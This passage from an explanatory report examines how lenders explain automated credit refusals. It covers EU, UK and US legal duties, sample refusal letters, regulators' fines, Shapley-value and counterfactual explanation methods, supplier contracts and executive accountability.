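The directive takes effect through national laws, which member states had to adopt by 20 November 2025. Where a government was late, a refused applicant generally can't enforce the directive directly against a private bank. The applicant has to rely on the GDPR instead, which means making the harder argument that the decision was solely automated.

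In the UK, which left the EU before the directive, a customer refused by an automated decision has the four safeguards described earlier, including human intervention. British lenders must also name the credit bureau if they refuse someone because of information it supplied. An unhappy customer can complain to the bank, which usually has eight weeks to respond, and then take the case to the Financial Ombudsman Service for free. The ombudsman can order the bank to put things right, so it is often more useful to an individual than a court.

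### Two letters to Helen Marsh

A bank could send this letter in seconds, and in the US it would be illegal:

```
Dear Ms Marsh,

Thank you for your application. Unfortunately, you did not
reach the score that our lending policy requires. You are
welcome to apply again after 30 days.
```

The letter gives two explanations, the low score and the lending policy, and Regulation B expressly rejects both. It also doesn't name the credit bureau, mention the customer's right to a free report or include the standard notice about discrimination. She can't tell from this letter whether the bank made a mistake.

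An American bank could send this one instead:

```
12 October 2026

Dear Ms Marsh,

We have refused your application of 9 October 2026 for a
personal loan of 9,000 over 48 months. The principal reasons
were:

  - Your balances are too high compared with your card limits.
    (You owed 4,650 on limits of 5,000, or 93%.)
  - You have made too many recent applications for credit.
    (We counted 3 since 28 August 2026.)

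We based our decision partly on a report from [bureau's name, address and toll-free number]. The bureau did not make the decision and cannot give you the reasons for it. You can get a free copy of your report from the bureau if you ask within 60 days of receiving this letter. You can also dispute anything in the report that is inaccurate or incomplete.

[Credit score, range, date and key factors, if the bank used a
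score that the law requires it to disclose]

[Standard notice about discrimination, with the name and address
of the federal agency responsible for this bank]

[Bank's name and address]
```

US law does not require the figures in brackets under each reason. Including them takes the bank almost no extra work, because the engine has already stored them, and they give Marsh a specific claim to check against her own records rather than only a category.

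In the EU or the UK, the bank could replace the American paragraphs with the bureau's local details and add this:

A computer system made this decision. It used your income, your time in your job and the information in your credit report. We enclose the figures it used. If you had owed less than about 2,700 on your cards and nothing else had been different, it would have approved your loan.

You can ask one of our employees to review the decision, and you
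can send us any information you would like that person to
consider. Call [number] or reply to this letter. The employee can
change the decision.
```

The last sentence promises a review, so the bank has to provide one. If the employee who answers the telephone can only read out the reason codes, the customer doesn't get a review.

### Fines in Berlin and Hamburg

Regulators have fined lenders for failing to explain automated refusals. In May 2023, Berlin's data protection authority fined a bank 300,000 euros over a credit card application. An algorithm had refused the customer based on data from outside sources and his answers to an online form about his income, job and personal details. He had a good credit score and a high regular income, so he asked why. The bank gave him only general information about scoring and would not explain why it considered him a poor risk.

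The Berlin authority concluded that this had left him unable to challenge the decision properly. It did so almost two years before the Dun & Bradstreet judgment, so German lenders should not have been surprised when the CJEU required an explanation of the individual case.

In September 2025, Hamburg's authority announced a fine of 492,000 euros against a financial company for a similar failure. Algorithms had rejected credit card applications from several customers with good credit standing, and the company had not adequately answered when they asked why. In both cities, the authority penalised the missing explanations and did not have to show that the refusals were wrong. Such cases are much easier to prove than discrimination or a faulty model because the main evidence is the company's own reply to its customer.

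### The Apple Card inquiry

A lender can treat its customers lawfully and still fail to explain its decisions. In November 2019 the software developer David Heinemeier Hansson complained on Twitter that his credit limit on the Apple Card, issued by Goldman Sachs, was 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. Other couples reported similar differences.

New York's Department of Financial Services, the state's bank regulator, examined data on nearly 400,000 New York applicants. In March 2021 it reported no unlawful discrimination against women, but it criticised the card's customer service and lack of transparency. Many people who complained had assumed that a couple with shared finances would get the same credit limit. The bank had assessed each person separately, and someone who has mostly used a partner's card may have much less credit history of her own.

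The American rules on refusal notices did little for these customers. Regulation B requires a lender to give reasons when it refuses to grant substantially the amount of credit a person requested. Someone who applies for a card without naming an amount, and receives one with a low limit, has arguably not been refused. She could ask for a higher limit, and would be entitled to reasons if the lender refused. But the inquiry suggests that lenders should explain low limits too, if only to protect their reputation. A clear explanation on the first day might have settled many of the complaints that the regulator took 16 months to investigate.

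### Frozen accounts and blocked payments

The law gives less protection to a customer whose bank freezes her money than to one whose bank refuses her a loan. Regulation B defines an "account" as an extension of credit (Code of Federal Regulations, 2020), so freezing a current account is not an adverse action under ECOA. Refusing a card payment on suspicion of fraud usually isn't one either, even on a credit card.

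A bank that re-scores its cardholders every month and lowers the limits of the riskiest has to notify those customers and explain the cuts within 30 days. It doesn't have to if it cuts the limits of substantially all customers in a class, or if it cuts a customer's limit because the customer is currently behind on payments.

The FCRA covers more kinds of decision, because it applies to anyone who takes adverse action based on a consumer report. A bank that refuses to open a current account because a specialist bureau has a record of unpaid overdrafts therefore has to name that bureau. But if the bank's own fraud model freezes an account using only the bank's own payment records, there is no report to disclose. For example:

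- **A refused loan.** The customer gets specific reasons, the bureau's details and a free report.
- **A current account refused because of a bureau report.** The customer gets the bureau's details and a free report, but the bank doesn't owe her its reasons.
- **A current account frozen by the bank's own fraud model.** Neither law entitles the customer to anything.

A separate federal rule, Regulation E, covers disputed electronic payments. If a bank rejects a customer's report that someone stole her money, the bank must explain its findings in writing and tell her that she can ask for the documents it relied on. Bank of America's cardholders were therefore entitled to a written explanation when their claims were rejected, though the accompanying freeze did them more harm.

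European customers have somewhat stronger rights. An automatic freeze can be a significant decision under the GDPR, so a customer can ask for the same kind of explanation as CK. EU payments law also requires a bank that refuses a payment to notify the customer and, if possible, give its reasons. A bank that refuses someone a basic account must state the specific reason. All of these rights can be restricted when an explanation would interfere with a money laundering investigation.

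That exception is sound because a bank that explained its suspicions would help a real launderer move the rest of the money. In the UK, bank staff can commit a crime by tipping off a customer about an investigation, and US banks are not allowed to reveal that they have filed a suspicious activity report. But an innocent customer needs practical information more urgently than the name of the rule that flagged her. Without revealing its suspicion, the bank can often tell her that it has restricted the account, which documents to send, and how to ask for money for food and rent.

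Britain tightened its rules on closing accounts in 2026, after complaints that banks had dropped customers without saying why. For contracts agreed on or after 28 April 2026, a bank closing a payment account must usually give 90 days' notice, up from two months. It must also explain the closure in enough detail for the customer to understand it, and tell her how to complain. Exceptions include cases of suspected serious crime.

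The new rules apply to account closures but not to freezes. A British bank that plans to close an account in three months must explain why. An immediate freeze leaves the customer less time to find another way to pay her rent, but the bank may not have to explain it unless it counts as a significant automated decision.

### The rules compared

| Law | Trigger | What the customer gets | Deadline | Human review |
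|---|---|---|---|---|
| US: ECOA and Regulation B | Refused credit, a closed credit account or worse terms | Specific principal reasons, or notice of the right to ask for them | 30 days, plus up to 90 if she has to ask | No right |
| US: FCRA | A decision against her based at least partly on a consumer report | Bureau's details, any credit score used, a free report and the right to dispute errors | 60 days for her to request the free report | No right |
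| EU: GDPR | A solely automated decision with significant effects | On request, which data the company used and how | One month, or three for complex requests | Yes, if the bank relies on contract or consent |
| EU: Directive 2023/2225 | A credit assessment that involves automated processing | Explanation, and a chance to give her view | None set for the review | Yes, of the assessment and the decision |
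| UK: automated decisions | A significant decision without meaningful human involvement | Information about the decision, and a chance to make representations | One month for access to her data, eight weeks for a complaint | Yes |
| UK: account closures | A bank ends a payment account contract agreed on or after 28 April 2026 | A specific explanation, and how to complain | Usually 90 days before closure | No specific right, but she can go to the ombudsman |

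## Can a refusal by a machine-learning model be explained truthfully?

Helen Marsh's bank may have a legal duty to tell her the actual reasons for her refusal, but its model returned only a default probability of 12%. The bank needs a separate method to work out which facts about her raised that figure. Addition and subtraction are enough for the scorecards that lenders have used for decades. But if the model is made up of hundreds of small decision trees, two careful methods can give different reasons for the same refusal, and both can be accurate.

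### Reading the reasons off a scorecard

A scorecard awards points for each fact about an applicant, based on how past borrowers behaved, and adds them up. Suppose 20% of the borrowers who defaulted were using more than 90% of their card limits, compared with 5% of those who repaid. That band has a "weight of evidence" of ln(20% / 5%), or about 1.39, which counts against anyone in it. The lender multiplies such weights by fitted coefficients to get each characteristic's contribution to the score, as Sudjianto and Burakov (2026) explain in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*.

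If Marsh's bank used a scorecard with four characteristics, her 571 points might break down like this:

| | Marsh | Her points | Average for applicants who narrowly passed | Average for all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card limits in use | 93% | 95 | 112 | 108 |
| Recent applications | 3 | 110 | 118 | 124 |
| Time in job | 7 months | 126 | 128 | 133 |
| Missed payments | None | 240 | 230 | 205 |
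| Total | | 571 | 588 | 570 |

The pass mark is 584. Compared with people who narrowly passed, Marsh is 17 points short on card use, 8 on recent applications and 2 on time in her job, and 10 points ahead on missed payments. The bank would therefore name card use and recent applications as its reasons. The CFPB's official comments on Regulation B allow this method, as well as a comparison with all applicants. That comparison would rank recent applications first (14 points short) and card use second (13 points short), so the letter would still give the same two reasons.

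A scorecard's weakness is that it gives the same points for a fact whatever else is in the file. Sudjianto and Burakov give the example of someone using 85% of their card limits, which has the same weight of evidence whether the person has fifteen years of clean credit history or two years with recent late payments. A machine-learning model can treat these two people differently, which may make it more accurate, but card use then has no fixed number of points for the bank to look up.

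### Shapley values

Tom Reid, another imaginary applicant, has a heavy debt burden (D), a short credit history (H) and some missed payments (M). The bank's model uses only these three features and estimates a 12% chance that he will default. Its average prediction for approved borrowers is 4%, so an explanation has to account for a gap of 8 percentage points.

The bank can run the model with some of Reid's own data and fill in the rest from the records of approved borrowers. It does this for every combination and averages the predictions:

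| Reid's own data | None | D | H | M | D, H | D, M | H, M | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted default (%) | 4 | 6 | 5 | 7 | 8 | 10 | 8 | 12 |

Adding Reid's debt burden to an otherwise typical record raises the prediction from 4% to 6%, or by 2 points. Adding it after his short history and missed payments raises the prediction from 8% to 12%, or by 4 points. There is no obvious reason to prefer either figure, so the bank works through all six orders in which it could add the features:

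| Order | Added by D | Added by H | Added by M |
|---|---|---|---|
| D, H, M | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| D, M, H | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| H, D, M | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| H, M, D | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| M, D, H | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| M, H, D | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Average | 3.0 | 1.5 | 3.5 |

The averages are the Shapley values. A feature's Shapley value is its average contribution to a model's output over all orders in which the features could be added. For feature i out of n features, the general formula is:

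φᵢ = sum over all sets S without i of [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here v(S) is the prediction that uses the applicant's own data for the features in S, and |S| is the number of features in S. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly those features come before i. For Reid's debt burden, the formula gives 1/3 × 2 + 1/6 × 3 + 1/6 × 3 + 1/3 × 4, which is 3.0.

Lloyd Shapley devised the formula in 1953 to divide the gains of a cooperative game among its players. It is the only division that satisfies several reasonable conditions, including that the shares add up to the total, as Reid's do (3.5 + 3.0 + 1.5 = 8). Nair, Feng and colleagues at Wells Fargo proposed a version for refusal letters in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022). It compares the refused applicant with one approved record instead of averaging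 over many. They usually work with log-odds rather than percentages.

By this calculation, missed payments are the main reason for Reid's refusal.

### Compared with whom?

The bank could instead compare Reid with borrowers it only narrowly approved. Their average prediction is 7%, so there are 5 points to explain:

| Reid's own data | None | D | H | M | D, H | D, M | H, M | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
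| Predicted default (%) | 7 | 10 | 7.5 | 8 | 10.5 | 11.5 | 8.5 | 12 |

The same averaging now gives 3.25 for debt burden, 1.25 for missed payments and 0.5 for short history. Debt burden has become the main reason, although Reid, the model and the 12% haven't changed. Many of the narrowly approved borrowers have also missed payments, so Reid's missed payments no longer distinguish him much from them.

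Both results are correct. One shows how Reid differs from the bank's typical borrower, and the other shows how he differs from people who only just got a loan. A letter with two reasons would list debt burden and missed payments either way. If the letter gave only one reason, or if the model had 50 features instead of three, the choice of comparison could affect which reasons he is given.

Sudjianto and Burakov measured how often the leading reason for a refusal depends on the comparison group, using simulated credit records in which they knew each applicant's true risk. They refused the riskiest 20% and compared each refused applicant with 50 randomly chosen applicants who had narrowly passed. When they instead chose the 50 whom the model treated as most similar to the refused applicant, the leading reason changed for 32% of refusals. Imperfections in the model mattered much less. When they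 kept the comparison group but replaced the model with the true risk formula, the leading reason changed in only 7% of cases.

One of their simulated applicants had a seriously overdue account and was using 53% of his card limits. The random 50 also used 53% on average, but only about half of them had any late payments, so late payments were the leading reason. The similar 50 all had late payments but used only 27% of their limits, so card use came first. (The researchers picked this case because the change was unusually large.)

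Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, argue for comparing refused applicants with approved ones close to the cut-off. A refusal letter explains why the bank refused the customer rather than approving her, and it should show her where she fell short. This is a good reason not to compare her with ideal borrowers, but it doesn't settle which group to use, because both of Sudjianto and Burakov's groups had narrowly passed. A bank should therefore choose its comparison group before it sees any reasons, and record the choice in the decision log. It could also name the group in the letter, with a phrase such as "compared with applicants we narrowly approved".

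### Features that act together

If the bank changed only Reid's missed payments to match those of its approved borrowers, his prediction would fall from 12% to 8%. Changing only his debt burden would have the same effect. Missed payments still have the higher Shapley value, because a Shapley value is an average that also covers orders in which his other problems are absent.

Shanklin and colleagues give an example in which the difference matters more. A short credit history and high card use together raise an applicant's log-odds of default by 4, but neither has any effect without the other. Missed payments add 3 and recent applications add 2.5, regardless of the other features. The Shapley calculation divides the joint effect equally, 2 for each feature, so a refusal letter that gives two reasons will list missed payments and recent applications. If the bureau had wrongly recorded high card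 use, correcting that figure alone would remove the whole 4, but the letter would give the applicant no reason to check it.

Ranking features by how much correcting each one alone would help doesn't solve this. Suppose the model adds a penalty if an applicant has either of two problems, and the applicant has both. Correcting one leaves the penalty in place, so the ranking would give neither problem any weight. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that "accurate" is an incomplete standard. The bank has to decide what it is claiming when it lists reasons before anyone can test whether the claim is true. It could mean, for example, that these features account for most of the gap, or that correcting them would help most.

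### Features that overlap

Suppose the model gives equal weight to two features that both record Reid's missed payments, one from the bureau and one from the bank's own files. Each gets half of the 3.5, or 1.75. Debt burden, at 3.0, now comes first even though the bank has learned nothing new about him. The bank can prevent this by adding related features together before ranking them. But groups can be too broad for a useful letter. Sudjianto and Burakov put card balance, card limit and the share of the limit in use into one group, because any two determine the third. The group's total doesn't show whether the letter should mention a high balance or a low limit.

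Overlap also causes trouble when the bank fills in an applicant's record with other people's data. It could combine Marsh's balance of 4,650 with someone else's limit of 2,000, and have the model score a customer who could hardly exist. The bank could instead fill the gaps only with values that occur among similar people. But this can attribute the refusal to a feature the model never uses, because that feature tends to accompany one the model does use. Since Regulation B requires reasons based on factors the lender actually scored, such a feature shouldn't appear in an American refusal letter.

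### Do explanation tools agree?

Reid's three features have eight combinations, but thirty features have more than a billion, so most software estimates Shapley values from a sample. SHAP, a widely used family of methods for doing this, can give different results depending on the sample.

Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, ran SHAP five times on the same models and people, with a new sample of 100 comparison records each time. On a dataset of 45,000 credit records, the leading feature for one type of neural network differed in 42.9% of pairs of runs. On a much smaller German credit dataset, the most common leading feature ranked first in about 96% to 97% of runs. The results could also be unstable when the model was very confident in its prediction.

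A bank can avoid much of this random variation by grouping features and calculating the values exactly. With six groups, Sudjianto and Burakov needed only 64 model runs for each comparison record. Condensing the comparison records into a few clusters is riskier. Hwang and colleagues found that this made repeated runs agree much more often, but on the large credit dataset, the top three features then differed substantially from those based on the full records in 78% to 90% of comparisons. Consistent results may therefore still be wrong.

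Some of the instability comes from the model rather than the explanation tool. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) proves that SHAP values can be stable only where the model's predictions are stable. In its example, people of nearly the same age have SHAP values for age with opposite signs. Two such customers could receive contradictory explanations even if their SHAP values were calculated exactly.

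LIME, another tool, fits a simple model to the complex model's predictions for records similar to the applicant's, then takes the reasons from the simple model. In a comparison on credit-risk data, *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) reports that SHAP and LIME shared eight of their ten most important features but ranked them differently. SHAP ranked LIME's top feature eleventh. These rankings describe each model as a whole, but a similar disagreement over one applicant would matter a great deal in a letter with room for only four reasons.

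SHAP generally gave more stable results than LIME in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026). Nair and colleagues also doubt that LIME suits refusal letters, because a simple model that fits well near the refused applicant may fit badly near an approved one. SHAP therefore seems the better choice, provided the bank can justify its comparison group.

Many lenders buy their explanation tools. Stanford professors Blattner and Spiess (2023), in *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, tested some of these tools with FinRegLab, a US nonprofit that studies new financial technology. They used products from seven companies and several open-source tools, according to FinRegLab. They applied the tools to lending models built for the study and checked whether different tools gave consistent answers to the same questions about the same model. FinRegLab's fact sheet, *Explainability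 and Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting*, gives such tools fairly cautious support, concluding that they "hold promise" and that guidance from regulators could encourage more consistent use. A lender would still need to test a tool on its own model, and agreement between two tools is weak evidence if both use the same unsuitable comparison group.

Lenders can also manipulate explanations. Shanklin and colleagues note that explanations produced after a decision are ambiguous, which can let lenders choose ones that are hard to contest.

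### What would have changed the decision?

A counterfactual explanation states what would have had to be different for the decision to change. It doesn't divide up blame, so it needs no averaging over orders. The simplified three-feature formula in the previous section gives at least three such statements about Marsh. With everything else unchanged, the bank would have approved her automatically if:

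- she had owed less than about 2,700 on her cards instead of 4,650;
- she had made no recent applications instead of three; or
- she had been in her job for at least 46 months instead of seven.

All three statements are true, but the bank's letter mentioned only the card balance. The statement about her job would have been the most useful, because the bank had left out most of her four years at the hospital. With 48 months in the formula, her default probability falls to 5.7% and she gets the loan. Her job wasn't among the bank's two main reasons either, so neither kind of explanation led her to the bank's mistake.

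A bank that picks the smallest change for each customer will often pick the wrong one, because it doesn't know which changes are easy for her or which of its facts about her are mistaken. Nair and colleagues add that the line between approval and refusal is an estimate. Making the stated change also doesn't guarantee approval. By the time Marsh has paid down her cards, the bank may have a new model or a lower cut-off. If she borrows elsewhere to pay them down, she adds another recent application to her record.

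(It is also true that the bank would have approved her if its cut-off had been 13%. Neither Shapley values nor the usual counterfactual explanations mention this, because they treat the bank's policy as fixed and look for reasons only in the customer.)

Some applicants have no realistic way to get approval. Cheon, Friedler and Ustun (2024), in *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, trained models on public credit datasets and tried every possible change to each refused applicant's record. They ruled out only changes that nobody could make, such as getting younger. The table shows the results for two datasets and two types of model, logistic regression (the method behind most scorecards) and XGBoost, a form of gradient boosting:

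| Share of refused applicants | No change would win approval | One change would be enough | Two or more changes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| FICO home equity data, logistic regression | 22.2% | 41.0% | 36.8% |
| FICO home equity data, XGBoost | 53.1% | 25.3% | 21.6% |
| Give Me Some Credit data, logistic regression | 15.6% | 72.4% | 12.0% |
| Give Me Some Credit data, XGBoost | 11.5% | 76.0% | 12.5% |

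Real applicants would have fewer options, since the researchers counted many changes that would be hard to make.

Cheon and colleagues then used SHAP to pick four reasons for each refusal, about as many as a US lender would give. With logistic regression on the FICO data, 77.3% of the lists contained no feature that could win approval if changed on its own. For 59% of the applicants, no such feature existed. For roughly another 18%, one existed but SHAP did not pick it. A reason can also be true even if the customer can do nothing about it, so a bank that refused someone because of a bankruptcy should say so.

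The researchers also found refusals where the change that would win approval made little sense. One applicant was using 99% of her available credit. The model would have approved her at 66% or at 50%, but not at 55%. Another, with a monthly income of 4,100, could get a loan only if that income fell by at least 581. A counterfactual explanation would have been accurate in both cases, but useful mainly for showing the bank that its model was faulty.

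Cheon and colleagues propose ranking features by how likely a change in each is to lead to approval. Suppose someone has three existing loans and the model would approve him with two or none, but not with one. Two of the three possible reductions work, so the feature scores 2/3. If adding a guarantor always works, that feature scores 1 and comes first. The method would give no list to people whom no single change could help. An American bank can't use the method as its only explanation, because the bank must give everyone it refuses the principal reasons. The bank could provide both, with the reasons first and then any change that would have led to approval.

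Software that searches for counterfactuals can also be unreliable. In *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, the counterfactual tool DiCE was less stable than SHAP or LIME, and sometimes close to a baseline that ranked features at random. If a counterfactual changes only one feature, the bank can check it by running the model with the changed figure, and should do so before sending the letter.

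### When equally accurate models disagree

Two models can each make the right decision for 90 of 100 applicants and still disagree about 20 of them, if each model is wrong about a different ten. Researchers call this "model multiplicity". Whether those 20 applicants get loans depends on which model the bank chose, and the two models may differ only in the random numbers that the computer used in training.

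An explanation of such a refusal can accurately describe the chosen model but leave out that an equally good model would have judged the applicant differently. For example, a letter might tell Marsh that her card balances were too high, when another model would have accepted them. Changing the random numbers used in training also changes the reasons given. Hwang and colleagues found that, on smaller datasets, this usually affected SHAP's explanations more than drawing a new comparison sample did.

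The bank could keep a second model of equal accuracy and refer an applicant to a loan officer when the two disagree. If the models disagreed on 5% of 3,000 daily applications, five officers could read the 150 files. This would catch some arbitrary refusals, but a third model might disagree with the first two about other applicants, and officers may do worse than either model on complicated files.

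Model multiplicity also gives a bank more candidates when it searches for a less discriminatory model. A shorter paper from the FinRegLab project, also called *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, reports that automated tools that search through a range of alternatives can improve measures of fairness.

### Models simple enough to read

A bank can avoid many of these problems by choosing a model whose workings people can read directly. A generalised additive model, for instance, has a separate curve for each feature and adds up the heights of the curves. To explain a refusal, the bank compares the height of each curve for the applicant with its height for an approved borrower. Nair and colleagues show that this gives each feature's contribution immediately, without averaging over feature orders or drawing samples. The model can also include a few terms that combine two features, and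 the bank can split each term's effect between its two features with simple arithmetic.

Staff can inspect the curves before the bank refuses anyone. If the curve for income showed risk rising as people earned more, a manager would probably ask why. But Marsh's scorecard was as readable as a model can be, and the order of her reasons still depended on the comparison group. Overlapping features and equally good rival models also remain a problem in readable models.

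Researchers disagree about how much accuracy a bank gives up by using a readable model. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who advocates readable models for high-stakes decisions, argues that on tables of meaningful data they often do about as well as complex ones. Supporters of complex models reply that these models find combinations of facts that simple ones miss. In Sudjianto and Burakov's simulated data, for example, a short credit history raised or lowered the risk, depending on card use. In cases where the length of the history mattered, the standard scorecard weights pointed in the right direction only 28% of the time.

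But the researchers deliberately built that pattern into the data, and a readable model could represent it with one extra term combining history and card use. A bank should therefore compare a complex model with the best readable model it can build, rather than with its oldest scorecard. As in the earlier search for a less discriminatory model, a test may be too small to detect a slight difference in default rates. If the bank can't show that its complex model performs better, it has little reason to take on the extra work of explaining it.

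A large, well-measured advantage in accuracy would be harder to give up, because a less accurate model hurts applicants as well as the bank. It refuses more people who would have repaid, and they would get clear and truthful reasons for the refusal even though a better model would have approved them.

As a compromise, a bank can restrict what a complex model can learn. Nair and colleagues demonstrate their method on a monotone neural network, in which a feature can push the predicted risk in only one direction. If the bank specifies that higher income can never raise the predicted risk, no refused applicant could have got the loan just by earning less. The network can still combine features in complicated ways, so the bank needs Shapley values or something similar to explain it.

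Supervisors have yet to settle how much explanation to demand. *Managing explanations* (2025), from the Bank for International Settlements' Financial Stability Institute, which supports financial supervisors, warns that the limited explainability of complex models creates significant problems for banks and regulators, especially in critical business uses. According to GRIP's *BIS Report says regulatory action on AI model explainability is imperative*, regulators may need to balance performance against explainability so that banks can keep adopting AI. If Rudin is right about tables of customer data, the trade-off in lending may be smaller than this suggests.

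CDBF's *Explainability of an AI system*, in its summary of the paper, defines explainability as the ability to explain both how a system works and why it produced a result. Shapley values explain only the result. A supervisor who had these values for every refused customer might still not know how the model would treat the next customer.

### Can customers use an explanation to spot a mistake?

Even an accurate explanation may not help the person who reads it. In an online experiment reported in *Credit where credit is due* (2025), the UK's Financial Conduct Authority tested whether people could tell when a lending decision made with the help of an algorithm was wrong. Participants saw the decisions along with different kinds of explanation. Some decisions were wrong because the algorithm had used incorrect data, and others because its logic was flawed.

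The type of explanation made a significant difference, but its effect depended on the type of error. AFIA's *FCA releases Research Note on the role of AI in credit decisions* reports that a list of the data the algorithm had used made it harder for participants to spot incorrect data. The same list unexpectedly helped them challenge flawed logic. Lewis Silkin's *FCA publishes research note on role of AI in credit decisions* (2025) reports that participants also welcomed extra information about how the algorithm worked and felt more confident about disagreeing with it. A bank that asked customers only whether they liked its explanations could therefore choose one that made them worse at finding mistakes in their data.

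The result raises a difficulty for laws that give customers access to all their data, and for any bank that encloses a full list with its refusal letter. Customers still need the data, but they may find it harder to notice a wrong figure among 40 correct ones. The bank could print the few figures that mattered most in the letter and put the rest on a separate page. However, people judging examples in an online experiment may read differently from someone who has just been refused a loan and knows her own salary.

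A bank can run a similar test on its own letters. It could give 200 volunteers the details of an imaginary applicant and a refusal letter that contains one wrong figure. Half the letters would include the full list of data, and half only the main reasons with their figures. If 30 people in one group found the mistake and 55 in the other, the bank would know to use the second group's version.

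## Who is accountable, and what do bank supervisors examine?

A wrong refusal can begin at a company the customer has never dealt with. Suppose Helen Marsh's bank rents its credit model from a supplier, which runs the model on a cloud host's computers. The credit bureau has confused her with another Helen Marsh, so its report shows three recent loan applications when she made only one. With one application, the simplified formula used earlier gives her a default probability of about 7%, and the engine would have referred her to a loan officer. With three, the probability is 12%, and the engine refuses her.

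### One refusal, four companies

Each company can see and correct only part of this:

| | What it can see | What it can change | What it can explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit bureau | The entries in her report and which lenders sent them | A wrong entry | Why the report lists three applications |
| Model supplier | The features it receives, often without her name | The model, for all its client banks | How three applications raised the probability |
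| Cloud host | Whether the computers are running, but normally not the data on them | Capacity and security | An outage |
| Bank | Her application, the report and the model's output | The cut-off, the rules and the refusal itself | Why 12% led to a refusal |

The supplier's model worked as promised, and the cloud host's computers never failed. The bureau made the mistake, but it can't give Marsh a loan. Only the bank can reopen her file, and it has no reason to doubt the report unless she complains.

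US law requires credit bureaus to follow reasonable procedures to make their reports as accurate as possible, and Marsh can sue one that doesn't. Her rights also depend on how the data reached the lender. PYMNTS's *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) gives the example of a lender that reviews an applicant's rental history. If the history came from a company that counts as a credit bureau under the FCRA, a refused applicant has the same rights as with any other bureau report. If the lender asked her landlord directly, the FCRA mainly lets her find out what kind of information the landlord gave.

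The bank remains responsible for its own duties, whoever is at fault. ECOA requires the lender to give reasons, and the lender can't comply by sending Marsh to a supplier she has no contract with. A contract that settles who pays for a mistake can't release the bank from its duties to customers.

A bank can rarely pass the full cost of a supplier's error on to the supplier. Suppose the supplier's software misreads payslips, the decision engine wrongly refuses 9,000 people as a result, and the bank pays each of them 250, a total of 2.25 million. If the contract limits the supplier's liability to one year's fees of 600,000, the bank bears the other 1.65 million, along with any penalty.

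### What a supplier contract has to secure

The Federal Reserve, the FDIC and the OCC jointly adopted the main American guidance on suppliers in June 2023. They had published a draft in the Federal Register, *Proposed Interagency Guidance on Third-Party Relationships* (2021). The agencies divide a supplier relationship into planning, checks before signing, contract negotiation, monitoring and termination. They hold that a bank remains responsible for ensuring an activity is carried out safely and lawfully when it pays a supplier to do it.

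The guidance lists subjects for a bank to consider in a contract, without prescribing the wording. For a rented credit model, a careful bank might insist on terms like these:

```
1. The supplier gives 30 days' notice of any change to the model and
   keeps each old version in working order for three years.
2. With every refusal, the supplier returns the features that
   contributed most and states the comparison group it used.
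3. The bank, its auditors and its supervisors may test the model on
   any records they choose.
4. The supplier reports any fault that could have changed a decision
   within 24 hours and helps the bank find the customers affected.
5. The supplier names its own suppliers and binds them to terms 1-4.
6. The bank may suspend the service at any time. If the contract ends,
   the supplier keeps the model running for six more months.
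```

An American bank needs the second term most. If the supplier won't provide accurate reasons, and the bank can't work them out by running the model itself, the bank can't write a lawful refusal letter. It could still use the model to approve people, but every refusal would need some other basis.

The third term avoids much of the dispute over trade secrets. A supplier may have good reasons not to hand over its formula, but the bank can still learn a lot about it by submitting 1,000 made-up applications and changing one figure at a time. The fifth term matters because the supplier may have bought the software that reads payslips from another company. Without this term, that company could be responsible for a fault but have no obligations to the bank.

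A large bank can probably negotiate all six. A small credit union that rents the same model may have to accept the supplier's standard contract or go without the model. Federal supervisors can help a little, because the Bank Service Company Act lets them examine many services that a supplier performs for a bank as if the bank performed them itself. In a joint paper published by the Consumer Bankers Association (2026), bank trade groups discuss the Act as "a tool for vendor accountability" and also call for regulators to support standards and certification for suppliers.

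Certifying a supplier's model would spare hundreds of banks from sending that supplier nearly the same questions. But the certificate can't cover how each bank uses the model. A model that works well on salaried applicants in one state may rank seasonal workers in another inaccurately, and each bank chooses its own cut-off.

### Senior managers in the UK

British regulators can also ask which executive was responsible. Under the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which has applied to banks since 2016, each senior manager has a written statement of responsibilities, and the bank keeps a map showing how these responsibilities fit together. If Marsh's bank were British, the head of retail lending might answer for the cut-off, the chief risk officer for checking the model, and the chief operating officer for the supplier.

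A mistake by the engine wouldn't by itself make any of them personally liable. The regulator would have to show that the bank broke a rule, that the manager was responsible for that part of the business, and that the manager didn't take the steps someone in that position could reasonably have taken to prevent the breach.

The best guide to accountability when a bank uses a supplier is a case about an ordinary computer system. In April 2018 TSB, a British bank, moved its customers' accounts to a new platform that a sister company had built and ran. The move left a significant proportion of TSB's 5.2 million customers with trouble using their accounts. Regulators fined the bank £48.65 million in 2022. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks' financial soundness, fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620.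 It found that he had not taken reasonable steps to ensure that TSB managed the outsourcing properly, which included getting enough assurance that the sister company was ready.

An executive who accepts a model supplier's certificate without asking anything further would be in a similar position. An executive who has a team test the model, reads the results and delays the launch when they look wrong has a good defence, even if the model later fails in a way nobody foresaw.

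Such fines are rare, and Abarca's was tiny compared with the bank's. The map of responsibilities may do more good than the fines, because it requires a bank to decide before a launch who will answer for the engine. American regulators can also fine individual bankers or ban them from the industry, but they have no equivalent requirement for every bank to assign responsibilities in advance, so after a failure they may first have to work out who was in charge.

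### When does a decision engine count as a model?

Model risk management is a bank's process for listing, testing, approving and monitoring the models it relies on. American banks managed their models under SR 11-7, the model risk guidance that the Federal Reserve and the OCC issued in April 2011, until the two agencies and the FDIC replaced it on 17 April 2026. The Federal Reserve calls the new guidance SR 26-2, and the OCC calls it Bulletin 2026-13.

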